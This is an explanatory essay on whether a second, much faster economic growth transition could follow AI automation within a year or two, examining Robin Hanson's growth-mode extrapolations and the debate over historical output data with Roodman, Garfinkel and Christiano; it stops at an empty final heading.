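# Could a second, faster economic transition follow AI automation within a year or two?

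## The claim, and what would count as a second transition

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, estimates that world economic output doubled about every thousand years when most people farmed, and that it now doubles about every fifteen years. Many people expect a similar speedup if artificial intelligence (AI) and robots come to do nearly all the work that humans do today. Hanson has suggested that this speedup might soon lead to yet another.

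The suggestion appears in one sentence of Hanson's blog post *AI risk, again* (2023). Hanson wrote that, if past trends continue, the world economy will likely enter a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries, and afterwards may double every few months or faster. He thought the most likely cause was a shift to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps in the form of whole brain emulations, or "ems", which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as those people would. He added that a further change, to still faster growth, "might plausibly occur" within "a year or two from then".

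Hanson calls the first change likely if the trends hold and the second only plausible, and he admits to knowing very little about the second. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about his book on ems, he said that the em era might last only a year or two, "after which something else may happen, I know not what". The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), quotes a similar admission that even if humans survive the em era, Hanson "can say little about what might happen after that".

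Hanson does have a trend. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to the 2023 post, grants that the trend exists but questions what rule allows anyone to extend it, since good predictions usually come from knowing causes. Hanson answered in the comments that his critic had offered no other basis for estimating the rates. Both have a point, because a pattern across a handful of eras can suggest a date, but the date isn't believable without a mechanism.

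### Doubling times and growth modes

A growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate, and it is the handier number when speeds differ a lot. Starting from an output of 1:

| Doubling time | Output after one year | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1,024 |
| 1 month | 4,096 | about 10³⁶ |

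Doubling every month for ten years would multiply the economy by about 10³⁶, which is physically impossible. Anyone who expects monthly doubling must therefore expect it to end fairly soon, either because the economy hits a limit or because something else takes over. A year or two of monthly doubling contains 12 to 24 doublings, which would take 180 to 360 years if the economy doubled every fifteen years. Hanson's "year or two" comes from measuring the length of eras in doublings.

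A growth mode is a period in which the economy doubles at a roughly fixed interval. Growth in such a period can be steady. US growth, for instance, has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The term goes back to Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, where he also explains how one mode gives way to another. Some parts of an economy always grow much faster than the whole, and nearly all of them slow down as the size of the rest of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one keeps growing at the same rate until it makes up most of the economy, and total growth then rises to match. Science may be an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

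A change of this sort can look sudden from outside. Suppose a sector with 1 percent of output doubles every year while the rest of the economy doubles every fifteen. The new sector has little effect on total output for the first few years, but after about seven it makes up half the economy.

The first transition is the change from today's economy to one in which AI and machines do nearly all the work and output doubles in about a year or less. This definition includes estimates slower than Hanson's. For example, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year with no new technology.

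The second transition is a later change from that automated economy to one that grows many times faster. A doubling of the growth rate would be a poor candidate, because in Hanson's 1998 reconstruction each growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before. A hundredfold increase would shorten a doubling time of a month to about seven hours, and a doubling time of a year to a little under four days.

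### A new mode, a later stage, or a smooth climb

Writers on growth after automation have at least three different things in mind when they describe further acceleration.

Hanson's second transition would be a new growth mode. The automated economy doubles every month, say, for a dozen doublings or more, until something unlocks a faster process and growth quickly settles at a new steady rate. He guesses that a pair of innovations in calculating and communicating might unlock it. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint* he noticed that such a pair appeared around the middle of each past era: reasoning and language among foragers, mathematics and writing among farmers, and computers and electronic communication in the industrial era. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, yet it is hard to imagine the following era without them. Ems might develop their own pair, perhaps a language for expressing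 brain states or a better kind of prediction market for pooling what they know. Hanson calls these ideas "crude speculations", and they rest on only three data points. If the pattern held, we could not predict the next jump from steady growth figures.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe something else in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They start from a single feedback loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and divide its course into stages:

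- AI directs human manual workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, once.
- Robots replace those workers and make more robots, whose number at first doubles in something like a year.
- Nanotechnology takes over, with very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. Doublings might by then take days or weeks.

*When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, covers the same stages and the case for weekly doubling. Going from yearly to weekly doubling is a fiftyfold increase in speed, easily enough to count as a second transition, but it would be a later stage of the same explosion.

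It might also have no visible joints. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If the figure is three, and the rate goes up in steps, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine. Nothing in the series marks the start of a new era. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy and each doubling takes less time than the last. David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, sees the human past in much this way: the bigger the economy has become, the faster, on average, it has doubled. (Roodman's figures also suggest that Hanson's fifteen years is a little short for the present, since world output in 2019 was twice that of 2000.)

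Hyperbolic growth, taken literally, reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. A feedback loop reaches infinity in finite time only if the length of each cycle shrinks towards zero, and Ord expects the faster-than-exponential phase to end when cycles can get no shorter. Ord is writing about AI that improves AI, but the argument also applies to factories, because building a new factory takes some minimum time.

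Successive doubling times would help to tell these cases apart. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, once proposed such a test for the approach of advanced AI, asking whether world output will complete a doubling in four years before it first completes one in a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, repeats this test. One could also ask whether output will double in a year before it first doubles in a week. A new mode would produce several doublings of about equal length and then a much shorter one, whereas under smooth acceleration each doubling would be shorter than the last. A later stage of a single industrial explosion could produce either pattern, depending on how abruptly nanotechnology came into use. For the question of timing, any of the three would count as a second transition, so long as growth ends up many times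 faster than it was when automation was complete.

### Which explosion comes first

Hanson expects physical production to speed up first. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post he wrote after his book on ems, he observes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. Growth is slower than this because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and the number of human workers grows slowly. If machines could replace almost all workers, that limit would disappear and the economy could double every month or so (economists call the standard model of this the AK model). Hanson says an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would come after this change in factories, because it requires machines at least as smart as humans. Even then, he doubts it would be one of the great jumps, since he counts only about five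 of those in all of history, compared with millions of imaginable feedback loops.

The argument about order has a gap. Machines as smart as humans might exist for years before anyone builds enough robots to staff the factories, and the machines could spend those years on AI research.

Davidson and Hadshar expect just that. They argue that cognitive tasks are easier to automate than physical ones because the work is virtual, there is far more data to learn from, and the most important tasks, such as AI research, are less varied. They also think the industrial explosion would be slower than the intelligence explosion. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while the efficiency of robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. A newly trained AI system can also run as millions of copies immediately,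 whereas even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to produce in such numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a similar order, with a burst of new technology between the intelligence explosion and the industrial one.

Which transition counts as the second depends on when an intelligence explosion would happen. If Hanson is right, the first transition is the arrival of machine labour, and an intelligence explosion is one candidate for the second. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, the intelligence explosion is well under way before machines do nearly all the work, so it is part of the lead-up to the first transition. The second could then come from nanotechnology or something else that automated research has produced by that time.

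The order also affects the length of the gap. If automated researchers had a few years' start, they might finish designing the next production technology by the time robots were ready to build it. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before any industrial explosion, in which case the two transitions could merge.

Some people don't accept that there are two separate explosions, one following the other. Tamay Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "intelligence explosion" is not a very useful concept. He compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion".

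### When the clock starts

Hanson's phrase "from then" could refer to the beginning or the end of the first transition. He is clearer in a talk on his book *The Age of Em*, where he describes a transition of ten years or less, then an economy that doubles roughly every month, a pace that "would continue for a year or two". So the year or two starts when machines already do nearly all the work. It does not include the earlier years when AI is merely useful, or even as capable as people but there are too few robots.

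It matters a lot when the year or two starts. Binder modelled what would happen if AI that could do all human cognitive work arrived today. In the model, total output takes several years to double for the first time, because the economy starts with few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. A year or two counted from the day such AI arrived would therefore end before the first transition did.

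"Nearly all" is deliberately looser than "all". Binder points out that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

Binder's calculation holds technology fixed, so it isolates the effect of automation alone. But Binder expects technology to change. Within a few doublings, AI minds would vastly outnumber human ones, and what they built would transform production "more radically still". At one doubling a year, that would take a few years, somewhat later than Hanson's date.

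The length of the gap matters because people and institutions would have only that much time to adapt. MacAskill and Moorhouse stress that faster technology does not make humans think or learn faster, and that many institutions keep to rigid schedules. Their example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead and held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. In 15 days, an economy that doubles monthly would go through half a doubling, or about fifty doublings if growth sped up another hundredfold.

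Hanson thinks ems would typically run at a thousand times human speed, so a gap of a year or two between the transitions would feel like a millennium or two to them. Humans would live through it at normal speed, retired and dependent on wealth in an economy they no longer ran. Hanson told MIT IDE that both humans and retired ems "will care greatly" about what comes next. If the transitions were decades apart, people could see which laws and property rights had survived the first and repair the rest. But a year or two is shorter than most terms of office, so any protections for people in the second transition would probably have to be in place before the first ended.

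## How the "year or two" is derived from economic history

Hanson derived his "year or two" by multiplying the number of times an economy doubles within one growth mode by the time each doubling takes. He estimated both in the paper that introduced growth modes, by fitting curves to two million years of world output. The fits described here come from his May 2000 revision. He revised the paper again that October, and the forecast became slightly faster.

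### Two million years of world output

Nobody recorded world output until the last century or two, so J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated it from population. Through most of history people lived close to subsistence, so total output was roughly the number of people multiplied by a subsistence income. DeLong refined the estimate by assuming that people were a little richer when population grew faster. Hanson used DeLong's series and, as David Roodman notes in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, was the first to study output rather than population over so long a span.

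Only two of the 54 data points in Hanson's version fall before 10,000 BC. For those two, he replaced older guesses with newer estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million in 750,000 BC. By 10,000 BC there were perhaps four million. These figures imply that the population doubled about every 220,000 years across the first gap and about every 250,000 across the second. Those rates are similar, but three figures are too few to show whether growth was steady within each gap.

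DeLong (1998) reckoned that about three-quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800. He therefore multiplied output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words. This judgement adds two doublings to the industrial era. DeLong also published the series without the adjustment, but Hanson used the adjusted version, which DeLong preferred.

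### Fitting a chain of growth modes

Hanson asked how few steady growth rates could reproduce this history. His simplest model treats world output as the sum of modes, each of which doubles at its own fixed interval. He chose the doubling times and starting sizes that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so a 10 percent error counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1950.

This took four modes, with an average error of 1.8 percent. Three modes gave a visibly much worse fit. (The best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004, though other researchers still read the same history as one smooth acceleration.)

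The four modes doubled every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three have obvious names (hunting, farming and industry), but the 58-year mode, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, does not. Hanson suspected that it appeared only because a plain sum can't produce a slow changeover.

He therefore tried a more flexible way of combining modes, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

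output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

Total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is what the old mode would produce alone, y is what the new mode would produce alone, and a is estimated by fitting the model to the data. If a is 1, output is the sum of the two. If a is very large, output equals whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches instantly from one to the other. If a is close to zero, the modes boost each other and the growth rate climbs slowly from the old level to the new.

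With this form, three modes were enough and the average error fell to 1.7 percent. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as a reference point for the time before humans:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speedup over previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
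| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The brain row measures the largest animal brain alive at the time, which is not directly connected to economic output. The row matters because its 16 doublings are the most in the table and set the top of Hanson's range.

The industry row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, though world output actually doubles about every fifteen, and it dates the takeover by industry to 2020. Hanson explains this mismatch by saying that we are in the middle of a very gradual transition. For the change from hunting to farming, the fitted value of a was 2.4, which makes for a sharp break, as you'd expect when farmers and hunters compete for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, which makes for a gradual change, as you'd expect when better farming frees workers for factories and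 factories supply better tools to farms.

When the old and new modes are equal in size, the formula makes total output 2^(1/a) times what either would produce alone. That is 1.3 times for farming but about 1,600 times, or more than ten doublings, for industry, because industry's value of a is so low. Industry could therefore have produced over nine doublings by 2000 without having arrived by this definition.

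The 6.3-year figure predicts the doubling time that growth was heading towards, but the economy has not moved towards it. Output took about 19 years to double after 2000. The data also gave Hanson little reason to prefer this fit. Both models have the same number of adjustable parameters, and the CES version reduced the total squared error by only 8.5 percent.

### Why an era might last a certain number of doublings

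Hanson measures eras in doublings rather than years because a growth mode may need the economy to reach some minimum scale before it can work at all. He explained this in an essay that Hal Finney (2004) circulated on a mailing list under the title *Robin Hanson: The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. Perhaps humans could not grow through culture until animal brains were large enough, farming could not start until hunters lived densely enough, and industry could not start until there were enough farmers. Hanson calls this the "enabling scale". If it determines when the next mode can start, an era ends once the economy has grown by a certain factor, such as the 256-fold growth of eight doublings, whether that takes seven thousand years or eight months.

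Enabling scales would explain why eras end, but not why the thresholds should be evenly spaced, since brain size, the density of hunters and the number of farmers are very different quantities. The essay also mentions an earlier mode, the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies doubles every ten billion years. Brains grew about 300 times faster, which fits the pattern of speedups. But the universe has barely completed one doubling, far short of the usual eight or more doublings.

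Hanson's 2000 paper also suggests a version in which each unit of output brings the same small chance, every year, of finding the next mode. A fast-growing economy spends less time at each size, so it has to grow larger to get the same number of chances. An economy in a mode 200 times faster than the previous one would have to grow about 200-fold to get as many chances as before. This version therefore implies that an era's growth factor should roughly match the speedup that began it.

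The match is close for farming, which grew about 250 times faster than hunting and had multiplied output about 190-fold when industry took over. It is weaker for industry, which grew about 145 times faster than farming in Hanson's preferred fit and had multiplied output almost 600-fold by 2000, with no sign of a successor. An economy that doubles monthly would grow 180 times faster than ours, so by this reasoning it would last about seven and a half doublings, or seven to eight months. The calculation assumes that every new mode is as easy to find as the last, and nobody knows whether that is true.

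### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson estimated the speed of the next mode by assuming that each speedup is a random draw from the same distribution. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past speedups in the table gives doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this a "remarkably precise estimate".

Most of the precision comes from the choice of model. In the plain sum of four modes, growth sped up about fifteenfold when the 58-year mode took over from farming and about fourfold when the 15-year mode replaced it. Hanson's procedure then gives four possible doubling times for the next mode, of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message announcing the first version of the paper, gave a similar range of one month to four years. At four years per doubling, an era of eight doublings would last 32 years. So a gap of a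 year or two depends on treating the industrial revolution as one large jump rather than two smaller ones, and the two models fit almost equally well.

Hanson's forecast doubling times became shorter for a while and then longer again. In a later abstract of the paper, Hanson writes that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. *A note on historical economic growth*, by the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, quotes the later text as giving two weeks or less. The 2004 essay gives 7 to 16 days. Four years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expected a doubling time of between a week and a month. *The Age of Em* gives about a month or a little less, based partly on how quickly factories can reproduce their own mass. By 2023, Hanson expected a doubling every few months or faster.

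Part of the drift comes from where the calculation starts. In the 2008 article, Hanson says past speedups were between 60- and 250-fold. The figure of 60 comes from comparing farming with the fifteen-year doubling time observed today. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months. Getting a week to a month requires starting from the six-year doubling time in the CES fit, which the economy has never reached. The observed rate is a safer base, and the three-month figure it gives agrees with what Hanson wrote in 2023.

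### Turning doublings into months

The rule for the length of an era is:

duration = number of doublings × doubling time

Multiplying an era's number of doublings by its doubling time gives its length for the past eras that had sharp beginnings. Hunting went through 8.9 doublings of 224,000 years each, or about two million years. Farming went through 7.6 doublings of 909 years each, or about 6,900 years, which is the time between the takeover by farming and the takeover by industry in Hanson's fit.

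For an economy that doubles monthly, 8 to 16 doublings would last 8 to 16 months. Hanson does the same sum in Overcoming Bias' *Researcher returns diminish*, where ten doublings take ten months. (Overcoming Bias is his blog.)

The result changes in proportion to the doubling time. The last column of this table applies a further speedup of 60 to 250 times:

| Doubling time after the first transition | 8 doublings take | 16 doublings take | Doubling time after the second transition |
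|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 4 months | 7 months | 1 to 6 hours |
| 1 month | 8 months | 16 months | 3 to 12 hours |
| 3 months | 2 years | 4 years | 9 to 37 hours |
| 1 year | 8 years | 16 years | 1.5 to 6 days |

Hanson's estimate of a year or two is in the middle of the range his method can produce. If we start from today's doubling time of fifteen years and take a speedup halfway between 60 and 250 on a logarithmic scale, the new doubling time is a little over six weeks. At that rate, eight doublings take almost exactly one year and sixteen take almost exactly two. At the slow end of his 2023 forecast, with a doubling every three months, the second transition would come two to four years after the first. If automation brought only yearly doubling, as in Binder's estimate, the gap would be about a decade by the same historical pattern.

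The range of 8 to 16 doublings is also less secure than it looks, because it is based on only three completed eras, which had 7.6, 8.9 and 16 doublings. If the number of doublings in each era is an independent draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumes, the next era's number is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four. It therefore has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the earlier three, with a 25% chance of being lower than all of them and a 25% chance of being higher.

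The industrial era has already lasted more doublings than farming or hunting did. If it had lasted only as many, the CES fit would have put the next transition in 1976 or 1996. In the 2008 article, Hanson wrote that we seem "already overdue", unless our era is more like that of brains, in which case the transition would come around 2075. Such errors would matter much less after automation, because three extra doublings would delay a transition by 45 years in our economy but by only three months in one that doubles monthly.

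Hanson tested both of his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the twentieth century with what happened. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES fit predicted only 22-fold growth. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, almost the same as the 6.3 years from the full data, but it put the takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that timing estimates seem less reliable than growth rate estimates. This is some reason to trust the estimate of monthly doubling more than the estimate of how many months it would last, although the economy has not sped up since 2000, which casts doubt on the 6.3 years as well.

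### A transition longer than the era it leads to

According to Hanson, each past transition took less time than the economy had previously needed to double. The change to farming took a few millennia, whereas the hunting economy had doubled every 224,000 years. The change to industry took a few centuries, whereas the farming economy had doubled about every 900 years. If this pattern holds, the first transition should take less than fifteen years. Hanson estimates five years in *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, and ten years or less elsewhere on the site.

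So the first transition could last a decade and the era after it only a year or two. If an era has 8 to 16 doublings, each 60 to 250 times shorter than in the previous era, the whole era lasts between 3 and 27 percent of one old doubling time, which for us is between six months and four years. A transition that takes two-thirds of an old doubling time must last longer than the new era, so it makes sense that Hanson counts his year or two from the end of the transition.

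But the economy keeps growing in the meantime, so some of the new era's doublings may happen before it properly begins. In the essay that Finney circulated, Hanson illustrates a transition as gradual as the industrial one, starting from growth of 6 percent a year. Growth rises to 8 percent in 2042 (the dates are only an example), then to 14, 50, 150 and 500 percent in the next four years. Over those five years output grows about 28-fold, or nearly five doublings, and growth is still far below its final rate. If an era contains eight doublings in all, more than half have already happened by then.

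The CES formula makes the problem worse. If the first transition had the same low value of a as the industrial one, the new mode would produce more than ten doublings before it equalled the old. The hunting and farming eras each had fewer doublings in total, so by Hanson's rule the second transition would be due before the first was over. If the first transition were instead as sharp as the change to farming, the new mode would produce less than half a doubling before it equalled the old, and nearly the whole era would still lie ahead.

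One can avoid some of this by counting from the first year in which output doubles. Hanson writes in his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum that, in a gradual transition, the economy would begin to double annually within three years of the first noticeable change and might grow a million-fold within two more years. That growth would be about twenty doublings, more than in any era in the table. The second transition would then be due less than two years after the first year of doubling, provided that growth keeps accelerating towards a doubling every week or two.

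### Applying the rule twice

The 2000 paper is about the next growth mode. To forecast the second transition, Hanson has to apply the same rule again to an era that hasn't happened yet, which multiplies the uncertainty. If each speedup is between 60- and 250-fold, two together are between 3,600- and 62,500-fold. Starting from today's doubling time of fifteen years, the economy after the second transition would double every two hours to every day and a half. If the automated economy is assumed to double every month, the range narrows to between 3 and 12 hours.

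An economy that doubles every 3 to 12 hours would complete 8 to 16 doublings in one to eight days. The next mode would have a doubling time of 12 minutes or less and last a few hours at most. If the rule held forever, all the later modes together would add less than a day, and output would become infinite within about a week of the second transition.

In the paper, Hanson calls it "quite unreasonable" to expect an endless series of faster growth modes that makes output infinite in finite time, and says it may be more reasonable to wonder whether there will be just one more. Stopping at one more is sensible if the question is about the first transition, but a second transition would need another mode after that, and the data don't show where the series ends.

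The second transition would also come with much less warning. If it too took less time than the previous economy took to double, then in an economy that doubles every month it would be complete within a month. Hanson's illustration of the first transition includes at least a couple of years of unusual growth before the economy starts to double annually.

Another difference between the forecasts is that Hanson names a major shortage the first transition would end, but none as important for the second. He wrote in 2004 that it is hard to take weekly doubling seriously "without at least some account of how it could be possible". His account of the first transition is that machines would end the shortage of human labour, which takes about 70 percent of world income. He also argued in 2008 that an improvement in one small sector could never be enough. Even radical nanotechnology, he thought, would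 do little more than cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than a tenth of the US economy.

Hanson comes closest to an explanation in the post where he works out the ten months. He had been asking AI researchers how far their field had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level ability. He inferred that ordinary AI, built without copying brains, might need about three more centuries, or twenty doublings of the economy. If ems arrived halfway through, ten doublings would remain, and an em economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months. Ordinary AI would then catch up with ems. That would be a big change at about the right time, but he doesn't show that it would make the economy grow a hundred times faster. AI has also advanced far more quickly than those researchers expected. If ordinary AI replaces human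 labour before ems arrive, it will cause the first transition, so it can't also be the cause of the second.

When Finney shared the 2004 essay, he asked how it fit with another of Hanson's essays. Hanson had argued in that other essay that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very broadly useful technologies such as the computer, so no single new one was likely to push it quickly into very fast growth. This objection applies to both transitions. Hanson could reply that fast machine workers would absorb new technology faster than people do, which would help more with the second transition than the first. But an economy that doubles every month would have to rebuild itself around a new technology in weeks.

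Some of Hanson's readers think his whole extrapolation rests on coincidences. In his Overcoming Bias post, he extended several trends at once and got a doubling time of about a month, a business cycle of about a week and communities of a trillion. A commenter objected that collecting weak clues like these amounts to cherry-picking. Hanson answered that he was reporting all the big correlations he could see. This answers the charge of cherry-picking, but with so few eras, some correlations would appear by chance. Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in timing or speed, but he thinks Hanson's extrapolation is a reasonable best guess if they do.

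Physical limits may stop growth before a second transition can happen. Hanson cautiously supposes that the next growth mode doubles the economy only every two years and lasts for twenty doublings, more than any earlier mode. It would still end within forty years. He can't tell how many faster modes could follow, but he thinks growth would very likely reach fundamental limits "within a few decades at most". If the economy doubled every month instead, twenty doublings would take less than two years and make it about a million times larger. Physical limits might then stop its growth at about the time the second transition was due.

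## Whether the historical record shows distinct jumps

Hanson's method requires economic growth to jump from one steady rate to another, so that he can count the doublings at each rate. He has only two jumps, to farming and to industry, or three if the arrival of human hunters counts as a jump from the growth of animal brains. Other researchers have fitted a smoothly accelerating curve to much the same data, which would leave no periods of steady growth in which to count doublings.

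### The figures before 1800

Published estimates of early world population seldom differ by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) explains that researchers have mostly copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In an account for Coefficient Giving, Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A database that he uses to judge the estimates' accuracy has margins of error of 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC.

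The income estimates are no more reliable. DeLong inferred income per person from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He estimated that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000. The economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from $467 to $453.

The evidence for the hunting era is even weaker, because Hanson's series starts from two population estimates that Roodman disputes. The first, ten thousand people two million years ago, comes from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck. That evidence covers only people with descendants alive today, and many others may have lived at the same time. The second, half a million people in 750,000 BC, comes from multiplying an inhabited area by a population density, and the original author seems to have multiplied incorrectly. An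 area of 34.5 million square kilometres with 0.28 people per square kilometre would hold 9.65 million people. Hanson's series has only about four million in 10,000 BC, so if the area and density are right, the number of hunters fell over the last 740,000 years of the era.

Roodman uses an older guess of 125,000 people a million years ago, mainly because nobody has clearly improved on it. The population then doubles about every 200,000 years until 10,000 BC, a rate close to Hanson's. But it doubles only five times, compared with Hanson's 8.9, because Roodman's series starts later. The number of doublings in the hunting era therefore depends on the chosen start date.

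### One accelerating curve

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues noticed that the world's population had grown faster as it got larger. They extended the pattern and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they seem to have chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has roughly halved since.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for this pattern in 1993. A larger population produces more ideas, which everyone can use at once, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. While most people lived near subsistence, any extra output soon led to a larger population, so the population growth rate should have risen with population size. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years.

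Roodman uses the same idea for world output. Leaving out a small term for depreciation, his equation is:

growth rate = s × Yᴮ

Here Y is world output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, which is close to what Kremer found. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* interprets DeLong's output figures the same way. Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on output since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. For any B above zero, the equation predicts infinite output on a definite date.

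Roodman also adds a random shock at every moment to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Each shock changes the size of the economy, which affects all later growth, so small shocks can have large consequences. In twenty simulated histories with the same starting point in 10,000 BC, one economy took off by 3000 BC, while others had not done so by AD 5000. Actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of ten thousand simulated histories.

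In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. Roodman takes this as a sign that the economy is less stable than a century of even growth suggests, and that it could explode or collapse. He doesn't expect output to become infinite.

The date is not very sensitive to errors in the ancient data. When Roodman raised and lowered all the figures by their margins of error, which are largest for the earliest dates, the median moved only between 2043 and 2050. The date is far more sensitive to recent growth. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, and adding the next nineteen years of data made it sixteen years later.

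Roodman also checked whether the smooth curve could have predicted each point from the points before it. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the earlier data implied. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though the fits by then included the first part of the industrial surge. The four points since 1990 were all lower than predicted. Chance errors would be scattered, but these come in runs, with a burst of growth in the nineteenth century and then growth that is slower and steadier than the curve allows. Hanson's steps would produce a similar pattern. Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, so his smooth model's errors are good evidence for at least one jump.

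### Garfinkel's doubts about both patterns

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined the sources behind these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological datasets that he thinks economists had not analysed before, including some that use radiocarbon dates to track population. The better-grounded series were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He thinks a one-off change fits the data at least as well as steady acceleration does.

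Garfinkel also doubts that one equation could cover foragers, farmers and factory workers. Foragers who keep moving can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and animals and did almost no organised research. He mentions the economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that Britain changed first because trade had made English wages unusually high while coal was cheap, which made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines. On this account, the size of the world economy mattered much less than conditions in Britain.

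Roodman replied in the comments that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is greater than zero. Garfinkel agreed. His own fit to population figures before 1700 put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. Because that range includes zero, which would mean steady growth, and ends just below Roodman's estimate, the fit is only weak evidence about which of them is right.

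Roodman's other complaint was that hardly anyone in this debate, Hanson included, says what sort of errors to expect from a model. Without that, any curve can be said to fit, because whatever it misses counts as noise. He was quite open to sudden jumps, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they have all already happened, but he had no simple equation that would produce them.

Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration in the same discussion, though he agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very poor. He showed how much the conclusion depends on them. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate since 10,000 BC would imply a 13,000-fold increase before AD 1. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. But if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same reasoning gives about a hundredfold increase before AD 1, which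 is believable, so growth might have been steady for the whole era. An error of about a factor of two in one ancient figure is therefore enough to change whether the data fit Kremer's smooth acceleration or Hanson's distinct jumps.

Christiano still preferred the curve, because a model with three growth rates and two changeovers needs more adjustable parameters than one equation does and fits the fairly well-measured growth after 1500 badly. He granted that farming could have caused a real break, since growing food can overtake foraging. He was less convinced about industry, because a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies doesn't explain a jump unless something made them all change at once. Garfinkel answered that they did all change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason.

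The number of jumps is also disputed. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. He identifies three breaks, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, when the yearly amount changed. Hanson's preferred fit has only one break.

The industrial revolution is the only jump that is at all clear in the data, and people disagree about its shape. Hanson needs at least two jumps to get his range of speedups, from 60-fold to 250-fold.

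### What each reading implies for a second transition

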